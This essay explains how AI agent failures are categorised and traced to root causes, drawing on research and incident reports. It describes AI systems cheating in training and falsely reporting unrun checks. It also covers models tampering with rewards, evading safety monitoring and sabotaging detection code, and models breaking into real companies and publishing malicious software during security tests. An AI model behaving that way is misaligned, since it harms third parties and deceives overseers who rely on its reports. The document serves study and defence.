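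Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that two raters both assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one rater chooses A and B and the other chooses B and C, the index is 1/3. Three annotators labelled 200 failed debates, and their agreement was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the narrow ones. These figures can't be compared with kappa because they aren't corrected for chance. Chance agreement matters here because failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of all the failed debates.

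Model raters did much worse when they had to label whole debates directly. Pitre and colleagues gave several models the full record of a debate and the list of categories, and found the resulting labels unreliable, especially for narrow categories. The models struggled to judge whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake. The study's main procedure also used models but split the work into steps. A model summarised each debate with its supporting evidence, then proposed labels, and further steps matched these to the taxonomy. Compared with the labels that human annotators had settled on, this procedure had an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for narrow ones. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1.

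Raters can also fail because they lack the necessary evidence. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, studied how agents fail when the same tools come with different descriptions. They sorted each failure into one of seven categories using the first fixed rule that matched. To check the rules, they removed the automatic labels from 150 failed runs and asked three language models to classify the runs. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs. But the models never chose two of the seven categories, which accounted for 45 of the automatic labels, because those categories depended on software records the models couldn't see. For runs in the other five categories, 77% of the majority labels matched the automatic label.

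The audit therefore confirmed at most 81 of the 150 labels, or 54%, and left the 45 untested. Liu and colleagues point out that it also didn't involve human raters. They use the labels only to compare overall totals, not to explain individual runs. That is sensible if the errors are random, but a poor order of rules distorts the totals too.

### What the remedies cost

The best remedy depends on the kind of overlap. If one category contains another, reporting each level separately is usually enough. If two failures often occur together, raters need to be able to record both. If the overlap comes from a vague definition, the definition needs rewriting, and allowing more labels won't fix it.

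With **multi-label coding**, raters don't need a rule for choosing between overlapping categories. In the example with 100 failures, they count 80 for A and 70 for B, whatever order they consider the categories in. The main drawback is the time it takes, because raters have to consider every category for every trace. With nine categories and 291 failed runs, each rater in Yu and colleagues' study had to make 2,619 yes-or-no decisions. When one failure leads to others, the chain is also counted several times, so raters should mark which failure came first.

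Multi-label rules don't help if raters use only one label anyway. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* (2026), which introduces the second version of the networking company's taxonomy of AI risks, classifies the Replit deletion as "excessive agency", meaning that the agent exceeded its authority. It mentions the false statement about the rollback but doesn't label it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to influence a test's scoring. Cisco labels this incident as both reward hacking and excessive agency. A count based on these labels would include the attempt to influence scoring but miss the false statement about the rollback.

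**Separate axes** work well when two overlapping labels describe different aspects of a failure, as ATBench's labels for source, behaviour and harm do. Yu and colleagues recorded each run's failure categories and, separately, the stage at which it broke down. Their raters agreed on the stage with a kappa of 0.73. "Answer drift" could be split in the same way, with one label for whether the answer changed without new evidence and another for whether the group had a correct answer and lost it. A rater who has the reference answer can easily check the second.

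Each new axis requires another label for every failure and leaves fewer cases in each combination. The penetration-testing study spread 291 runs over 45 combinations of five stages and nine categories.

Raters can use **written boundary rules** to decide borderline cases. Yu and colleagues told their raters to record the stage where the main obstacle arose, not the stage where its consequences appeared. For example, if a system attacks the wrong web address and its attacks keep failing, the rater records the choice of address. Cisco has gone further and written a specification for each category, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in it.

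Such rules take time to write and test, and raters may not have the information that a rule requires. Under Cisco's rules, an agent that adopts a different goal by itself shows "goal drift", but if a user, an attacker or a document introduced the new goal, the case belongs under "goal hijacking". A developer needs to know which one occurred because the defences differ. But a rater who has only a news report, or a trace without the documents that the agent read, can't reliably tell them apart. It would be safer to label the change of goal and record its source on a separate axis, with "unknown" as an option.

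Cisco argues that no person can keep in mind a definition detailed enough for every borderline case, whereas a strong model can apply the full specification each time. That may make the labels more consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. The instructions that worked in Beesetty's study were short, so anyone who writes a longer specification should have two people label a sample independently and compare the model with both. Beesetty's two rounds took 179 and 142 judgements from volunteers, and a company that plans to label thousands of traces could collect a similar number.

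**Reporting co-occurrence**, or how often categories appear together, takes almost no extra work if raters have already recorded every category that applies. But the raw figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Pitre and colleagues found failures of consensus and recovery together in 78.6% of failed debates and interpret this as a sign that the two are entangled. Consensus failures appeared in 83.4% of these debates and recovery failures in 94.9%, so the two would appear together in about 79% (0.834 × 0.949) even if they were unrelated. The overlap is large because both failures are very common, and it gives no evidence of a link between them.

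By the same calculation, Beesetty's collapse and drift categories should appear together in 49.4% of failures, and they did in 49.2%. In these data, whether a failure has one label is almost unrelated to whether it has the other. This is a reason to keep reporting both, provided the labels become more reliable.

**Permuting the test order** means running the classifier again with its tests in a different order. This takes one more pass over the existing labels and no new ratings. Three tests have six possible orders, but a taxonomy with 14 categories has about 87 billion. There is no need to run them all, because a category's lowest possible share is the share of failures that fit only that category, and its highest is the share that fit it at all. A report could give both figures, such as 26.4% to 76.4% for collapse. This range shows how much the share depends on the order, but not which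 order is right. Both the reordering and the range require raters to have recorded every category that fit, not just the first.

**Merging categories** is the most drastic remedy. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy separated prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material a model processes, from jailbreaks, where someone gets a model to break its own rules. The same techniques can do both, as when a user pastes in a document that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. According to Cisco, five researchers would probably classify the hardest attacks differently, and forcing automatic detectors to separate the two categories made the labels worse. In 2026 Cisco merged them under "goal hijacking".

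Merging two categories can raise kappa even if raters get no better at telling them apart. Suppose two raters each classify the same 100 attacks as 40 prompt injections, 40 jailbreaks and 20 others. They agree on all 20 others but on only 50 of the remaining 80. Observed agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is 0.36 and kappa is about 0.53. Merging prompt injections and jailbreaks raises kappa to 1, because all 30 disagreements were between those two categories.

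The loss matters if the two categories need different repairs. For example, limiting what an agent may do after reading an outside document wouldn't stop a user from persuading the model to break its rules. Cisco therefore kept the source of the input and the relevant defences in the lower levels of its taxonomy. A detector can now flag an attack without classifying it as one or the other, and an investigator can add the detail later. But raters may disagree again at the lower level, so Cisco would need to measure agreement there before anyone relies on counts of attacks by source.

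## Can a failure category lead to the root cause?

A failure category can help investigators decide where to look, but they need further tests to establish the cause. Two agents can do the same thing for different reasons, and one flaw in training can cause failures in several categories.

### Root-cause analysis in four steps

Versions of root-cause analysis differ in detail, but most have these steps:

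1. Establish the sequence of events that ended in the failure.
2. Propose conditions that might have caused it.
3. Test each condition by asking what would have happened without it.
4. Choose repairs and check that they work.

Suppose the company with the office agent wants to know why the agent reported 42 checks it never ran. In the traces, the agent often reached its step limit before the check and then filled in a form with a box marked "checks passed". Investigators propose three causes: the form has no option for "not run", the step limit is too low, or training rewarded the agent for reporting success. They rerun 20 of the tasks in a copy of the system, changing one condition at a time.

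| Condition | Tasks with a false report |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | 12 of 20 |
| Form has a "not run" option | 3 of 20 |
| Step limit doubled | 10 of 20 |

The form looks like a cause, since changing it prevents most of the false reports. The step limit probably matters much less. The experiment doesn't show whether training contributed, because testing that would mean retraining the model. Training may explain why the agent ticked the box instead of leaving it empty.

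The category "reported a check it never ran" helps most when the investigators propose causes. They can compare 42 similar cases rather than study one, and they can look up what fixed the same behaviour in other systems. They can also count how often the behaviour occurs in the reruns and after the repair. The category doesn't help much with the sequence of events, because it describes only how the sequence ended, and it can't replace the reruns. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, likewise says that researchers have to describe failures before they can attribute them.

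The survey also reports a study of about 10,000 agent runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan at all. A developer who sees many failures labelled "deviated from the plan" might force the agent to follow its plans more strictly, which would make things worse if the plans are bad. Developers should therefore be careful about choosing a repair from the category alone.

Unlike investigators of plane crashes, investigators of AI failures can often run the failure again. But language models behave partly at random. In the example, the unchanged agent made no false report in 8 of the 20 tasks, so one good run after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

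### One behaviour, several causes

A model can behave correctly for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody could have told this from watching it play the original levels, because an agent that wanted the coin would have made the same moves. Someone had to move the coin to tell the two explanations apart.

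The same problem arises with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

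OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement of 29 April quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

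Restoring the old version is a fairly good test of whether the update as a whole was responsible, but it can't separate the effects of the individual changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 10% of questions, either of two changes alone raises this to 12%, and both together raise it to 30%. Each change would look nearly harmless when tested alone. Removing either one from the combined update would prevent most of the harm, so both would count as root causes under the definition used here. Finding such a combination among three changes can require testing up to eight versions of the model, and among ten changes up to 1,024.

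Sycophancy also has sources other than thumbs-up buttons. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large models tended to repeat a user's stated views even before any training on human feedback, presumably because they had learned from text in which people agree with each other. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people who compare answers for training sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI also saw memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

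| Possible source | A test that could separate it from the others |
| --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal | Train again without that signal |
| People's preferences when comparing answers | Train again with raters who check the facts first |
| Text from the original training | Test the model before any feedback training |
| Memory of the user | Ask the same questions with memory switched off |

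A rater could correctly label every one of these cases "sycophancy". OpenAI could then see which behaviour to measure, which it badly needed because its release process had no sycophancy test at the time. But it still wouldn't know whether to change the buttons, the raters or the memory. Of the four tests, only the memory test takes few enough resources to run on every complaint, so it makes sense to start there even if memory isn't the most likely cause.

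### One cause, several behaviours

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had nothing to do with coding, such as faking good behaviour and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

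Someone who classified these failures by behaviour would put them in at least four categories, and might assign them to four teams. Only the training history shows that they share a cause. Cheating isn't quite the root cause, because when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So there are at least two possible repairs: stopping the cheating, or changing what the model learns from it.

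The original evidence for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training, includes a similar result. Researchers trained models on code with security holes, and the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect went away when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

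That paper also contains one of the better tests of a proposed cause. It proposes that narrow training strengthens a "persona" that already exists in the model as a small set of directions in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Blocking those directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misalignment, which reached 45.4% at the highest strength tested. Running both tests is much better than running one, since blocking a large enough part of a model might stop almost any behaviour.

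Anthropic followed its 2025 experiment with a larger one. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke into systems outside its task to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader, so an investigator who tested it only with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing to classify.

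Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that learning to cheat is a plausible risk factor behind recent real intrusions by AI agents. The comparison supports that, but the later version had also had much more reinforcement learning. A third model, trained for as long on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, would show whether the cheating or the extra training to get high scores was responsible.

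The behaviours that follow from learning to cheat also vary between experiments. The 2025 model sabotaged safety research, while Qi and colleagues found no evidence of research sabotage in theirs. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that cheating on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. An investigator therefore can't rule out cheating in training just because one of its usual symptoms is missing.

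### Would a profile of categories be better?

Several failure categories together may be better evidence of the cause than one alone, much as a doctor learns more from a fever with a rash than from a fever alone. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test called EMERGE that scores eight behaviours separately, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and discrimination. They trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and compared each trained model with its original version.

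To rule out other explanations, they excluded test questions about the training data's subject and measured whether the model had become less capable. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues cite a similar earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful things. If such patterns prove reliable, an investigator could use a model's profile to guess which kind of training data to examine first.

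It is too early to rely on a failure profile to identify a model's training data. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some differences between profiles may be due to chance in training. They also started with known data and measured the resulting profiles, whereas an investigator would have to infer the data from the profile. A fair test would hide the training data, have someone guess it from the profile, and count how often they are right. Researchers also still disagree about why training on narrow data affects behaviour more broadly. Domingues and colleagues list explanations based on personas, the intent implied by the data, and the training process, each with evidence from different models and data.

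### When a label only sounds like a cause

Some taxonomies describe their labels as causes. *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as preparing financial filings or machining instructions. It includes a "failure root-cause taxonomy" for the tasks that Claude Code failed when running Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's Codex read the records of each failed run and wrote a report on what went wrong, citing the evidence. GPT-4o then classified the reports.

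| Group | Label | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Approach | Incomplete or abandoned | 17% |
| Understanding | Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| Understanding | Made-up data or results | 6% |
| Execution | Wrong output format | 10% |
| Execution | Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| Execution | Trouble with a graphical interface | 4% |

The three groups are mostly stages of work: understanding a task, planning it and carrying it out. "Incomplete or abandoned" describes a behaviour that can have different causes. An agent might stop early because it lost track of its instructions, judged the task impossible or had been rewarded for short runs in training.

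"Gap in domain knowledge" sounds like a cause, but the classifier's test for it doesn't establish that missing knowledge caused the failure. The test is whether an expert in the field would have avoided the mistake, which compares the agent with a different worker rather than with the same agent given the missing knowledge. An expert accountant would also avoid abandoning a filing halfway, but that doesn't mean the agent abandoned it for lack of accounting knowledge. A better test would be to put the relevant facts in the prompt and run the task again.

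Sun and colleagues add the understanding and approach groups together, get roughly three quarters of all failures, and conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge. But they define the approach group as failures where the agent understood the domain and chose the wrong plan. Only the 25% of failures with a knowledge gap directly support the conclusion. A company that believed the larger figure might spend its money on specialist training data when better planning would help more.

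Another part of the paper comes closer to testing causes by varying the model and the software around it separately. Pass rates spanned 16.8 percentage points across 12 models using the same software. Across three to five pieces of software using the same model, they spanned 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Opus 4.7. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it includes more models than pieces of software and a larger group usually has a wider range. It still gives a developer a reason to look at the model first, which the labels alone don't.

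Public incidents are harder to trace to a root cause because outsiders can't rerun them. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) present a scheme for labelling incidents in the AI Incident Database. The labels cover what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical causes may have contributed. Each label is marked "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than usual. Annotators link each label to passages in the news reports and explain their reasoning.

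In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The software's purpose, translation, is obvious from the reports. To identify the likely technology and causes, annotators look up earlier incidents with translation software and draw on expert knowledge. Here they conclude that the likely causes were biased data and too little training data, which is plausible given the many dialects of Arabic.

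Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in their first 41 incidents, and 49% of all labels were "known". The 49% includes the labels for purpose, which are nearly always known. If all the purpose labels were known, only about 39% of the labels for technologies and causes would be known.

The method carries an inherent risk that annotators will repeat earlier labels. If annotators blamed biased data for the first few translation failures, the next annotator will see those labels and may well blame biased data too. A researcher who later counts the labels could mistake the annotators' habit for a pattern in the failures. Counting only the "known" causes would reduce the problem but leave a much smaller dataset.

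The scheme's technical focus also leaves out what may be the best fix, which is to require an Arabic speaker to read a post before the police act on it. That would probably have prevented the arrest, however bad the translation. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents also have organisational causes and planned to add other perspectives.

### How hard is it to find the decisive step?

An investigator with a full trace can ask a narrower question: at which step did the run go wrong for good? In 2025 Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test for language models called Who&When. They defined a decisive error with a what-if rule:

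decisive(t) = 1 if the original run fails but succeeds once someone corrects step t, and 0 otherwise

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. This convention is reasonable for debugging, but it doesn't show which error mattered most.

The rule's result also depends on what happens after the correction. Suppose an agent misreads a currency at step 3 and drops a row from a table at step 9, and either mistake alone makes the total wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct too, so step 3 is decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent continue on its own from the corrected step. If it drops the row again, the run still fails, so step 3 is no longer decisive. Correcting step 9 leaves the currency wrong, so the run has no decisive error.

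Three experts labelled 184 failures in Who&When by reading the steps, without correcting and rerunning them. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best automatic method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer ones on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step responsible for the failure in 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long runs, which average 29. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, which would give the 39% a margin of error of about 18 points. Naming the responsible agent is easier,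 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long runs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. For one model with 7 billion parameters, a simple classifier that read these activations found the step in 48% of short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none. The classifier could have picked up the annotators' habits, such as a preference for early steps.

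The labels are still a problem. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each pick the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. They did this to build training data for ReCast, a tool that finds decisive steps from a model's internal activations.

| Result | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
| Sent to people for review | 384 | 26% |

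The failed runs average about 26 steps, so three judges who picked a step at random would all agree in fewer than one run in 600. The three strong models all agreed in half of the runs, so they were clearly responding to something in the traces. But they failed to agree in the other half, and they may have made the same mistakes where they did agree, as Beesetty's two model raters did when they used the same misleading instructions.

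ReCast's own accuracy varies enormously with the test:

| Test | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, long runs | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| Who&When, short runs | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 26% | 64% | 91% |

Who&When Pro's builders instead create its labels by inserting an error at a known step of a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. This makes the cause certain, which discussion between annotators cannot do. The task is also easier for ReCast, because the runs average only six steps, it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and an inserted error may stand out more than one an agent makes naturally. The 91% is therefore good evidence about inserted errors in short runs, but a developer with a long run from a new system should probably expect something closer to the 33%.

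A developer can still use such a tool to shortlist possible causes. On one set of 85 failures, ReCast's top-ranked step matched the labelled step 36% of the time, and its top five included the labelled step 78% of the time. The developer could then test for the cause by correcting each of the five in turn and rerunning the task several times. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model whether the run "could have succeeded" without a given error. This is the right question, but an answer based only on reading the trace is still untested.

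Some researchers no longer attribute a failure to a single step. Annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marked every step that contributed to a failure. They also excluded runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out, since that wasn't the agent's fault. Excluding these runs makes sense for testing tools that look for agents' errors, but it would remove the most useful cases for a company whose product fails every time the search service does.

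### The precedent from aviation

Accident investigators faced the same difficulties with pilots. In the late 1990s Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from accidents in US military aviation. They drew on James Reason's idea that a pilot's error is usually the last event in a series that began much earlier, often in an office. The system has four levels, and investigators can record factors at each of them. Applied to GPT-4o, the levels might look like this:

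| Level | Example from aviation | GPT-4o's sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts | A pilot descends too low | The model flatters users and fuels their anger |
| Preconditions | The pilot is tired | Reward signals favour agreeable answers |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots | Release checks include no test for sycophancy |
| Organisational influences | The airline cuts its training budget | Managers give user ratings more weight than testers' doubts |

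The entries for GPT-4o come from OpenAI's own account. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but its test scores looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. A taxonomy of model behaviour covers only the top row, but the other rows matter because they call for different repairs. If OpenAI had tested for sycophancy and acted on the result, the model would have been just as sycophantic, but most users would never have used it. Which condition counts as the root cause therefore depends on whether the failure is the model's behaviour or its release.

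HFACS has a mixed record on reliability. Its designers, Wiegmann and Shappell, reported a kappa of about 0.7 for commercial aviation accidents. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's adaptation on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement on both the detailed factors and the broad categories. Their raters were people who would use the system at work, and the reports were often less thorough than a full accident investigation. MAST's agreement figures also come from its designers, and agreement could be lower under similar conditions.

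Investigators can also record only what someone looked for. If accident reports describe the cockpit in detail and the airline's management in two sentences, the management categories stay empty, and a count across many reports will make pilots look like the main problem. Agent traces have the same bias because they contain every action the agent took but nothing about the decisions people made, such as skipping a test.

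### Is there a root cause at all?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that searching for a root cause is misleading. Investigators work backwards along a chain of events and have to stop somewhere, often at a person's mistake or the first thing they know how to fix, which they then call the root cause. In Leveson's view, accidents happen because a system fails to keep its parts within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as designed. The GPT-4o update is close to an example, since each change looked like an improvement by itself.

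Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, make related criticisms from healthcare. They object to the name because it implies a single cause. They also argue that investigations often lead to weak fixes, such as reminding staff to be careful, that hospitals seldom check whether the fixes worked, and that each incident is investigated in isolation.

Defenders of taxonomies can reply that investigators don't have to choose a single cause. HFACS allows factors at every level, and Pittaras and McGregor recorded nearly four technical causes per incident. The definition of a root cause used here also allows several. Categories also help with one complaint from healthcare, because they let investigators compare incidents that would otherwise be filed separately.

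I think this reply answers the charge that taxonomies assume a single cause, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. A list of four factors can leave out how they interact, and in the GPT-4o case the interaction may have been the whole problem. Longer lists also make it easier to avoid deciding which factors mattered, because almost any condition could have contributed to a failure. A report that names twelve conditions without testing any gives a developer little idea where to start.

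It would help if investigators recorded, next to each factor, whether they reran the failure without it, compared similar cases, or relied only on judgement. In the office agent example, they would record that a rerun supports the form as a factor, while the role of training is only suspected. The company could change the form now and count false reports again in a month. If the count stays low but the agent starts making false claims elsewhere in its reports, the suspicion about training deserves a more expensive test.

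## What did failure categories contribute to the investigation of the 2026 Claude incidents?

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. At first it mainly blamed the test setup. Six weeks later it had named two failure categories for the models' own conduct, and these shaped much of what it tested next.

### Three incidents, then four

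The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In such exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They measure what a model could do for an attacker, so Anthropic runs them without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt listed which systems the models were allowed to target.

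Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, described on 30 July in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to get the flag from its fictional target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database of customer records.
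- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target partway through the exercise, looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

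Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure is a model not acting as its developer intended. Anthropic concluded this because the prompts had ruled out internet access, the models repeatedly described real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning, and no model had pursued a goal of its own. The newest model had also stopped without being told to.

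That judgement picked one of two explanations, much as a single-label rule would. By 31 August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company no longer ranked them and blamed both operational security and the models' alignment. The full analysis followed on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which defines two categories:

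- **Biased reasoning:** the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness:** the model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

In August the company used the term "motivated reasoning" for what it later called "biased reasoning". The newer term implies less, because reasoning can be biased without a motive.

Neither category is purely behavioural in the sense used here. "Published malicious software" describes an act that a rater can find in the trace. To label the same run "biased reasoning", a rater has to decide what the evidence justified and whether the model gave it too little weight. The second label is more useful for choosing a repair, but raters are more likely to disagree about it.

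The September analysis also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

The July search had missed this run, so Anthropic searched again, covering about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up no other incident of similar severity. But a search for internet access can't find biased reasoning in a properly sealed test, so it doesn't measure how common that reasoning is.

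### What changed the classification

In July the company relied heavily on what the models had written about their own situation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It used four methods for the September analysis.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the trace | What the model did and how it justified this | Models don't write down everything that affects their actions |
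| Pausing the run to ask a question | Whether the model's account changes with timing or wording | The phrasing affects the answer |
| Rerunning from a chosen point with altered evidence | Whether that evidence changes what the model does | Earlier harmful steps stay in the context, and later tool results are simulated |
| Interpretability tools | Whether internal activations contain information missing from the text | The tools can produce false explanations |

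Reading the trace more fully showed how Mythos 5 handled signs that the internet was real. It wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of the actions examined. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to have come from real systems.

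Some of that gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies were asked a direct question and hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such output, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 for a simulation. After ten independent ones, they would be about 10 to 1 against it. Mythos 5 got far more than ten. Those outputs weren't fully independent, since a very good replica would produce them all, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in a replica.

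Investigators also used **follow-up questions**. They paused the Mythos 5 trace at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The last part of the fall came after the software had replaced the model's history with a summary, so lost detail may explain some of it, but the earlier and larger part came before any summary.

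The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

Questions can also lead the model to an answer. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer to a question that suggested bias. These concessions are weak evidence, because a sycophantic model might have answered the same way whatever it had done.

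**Rerunning with altered evidence** bears most directly on the July judgement, which implied that the models would have behaved better if they had known the truth. Investigators added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

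A more explicit cue did work. When one line of tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet, no rerun continued along the original route to publishing, though 22% looked for a simulated way to publish. A user reminder about which systems were in scope stopped 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but only 40% when it was three turns old.

Reruns also weakened the most reassuring evidence from July, that the internal research model had stopped by itself. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued until the session ended. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

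Interpretability added little. Investigators used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into a paragraph of text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, that paragraph included a sign that the environment was real. The tool also sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the phrase may only describe that text. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves, and the two categories do not depend on them.

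The company trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them, which is a fair reason for caution about the newer methods. But the reruns deserve more weight on whether better information would have stopped a model, because they changed the information and recorded what the model did.

### Comparing the three models

Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth and rated each model on a colour scale from red (most concerning) through orange and yellow to green.

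| Model | Treatment of evidence that the internet was real | Concern about real-world effects | Further finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Ignored strong evidence (red) | Treated the question as irrelevant to its actions (red) | Statements may not have matched its internal state (orange) |
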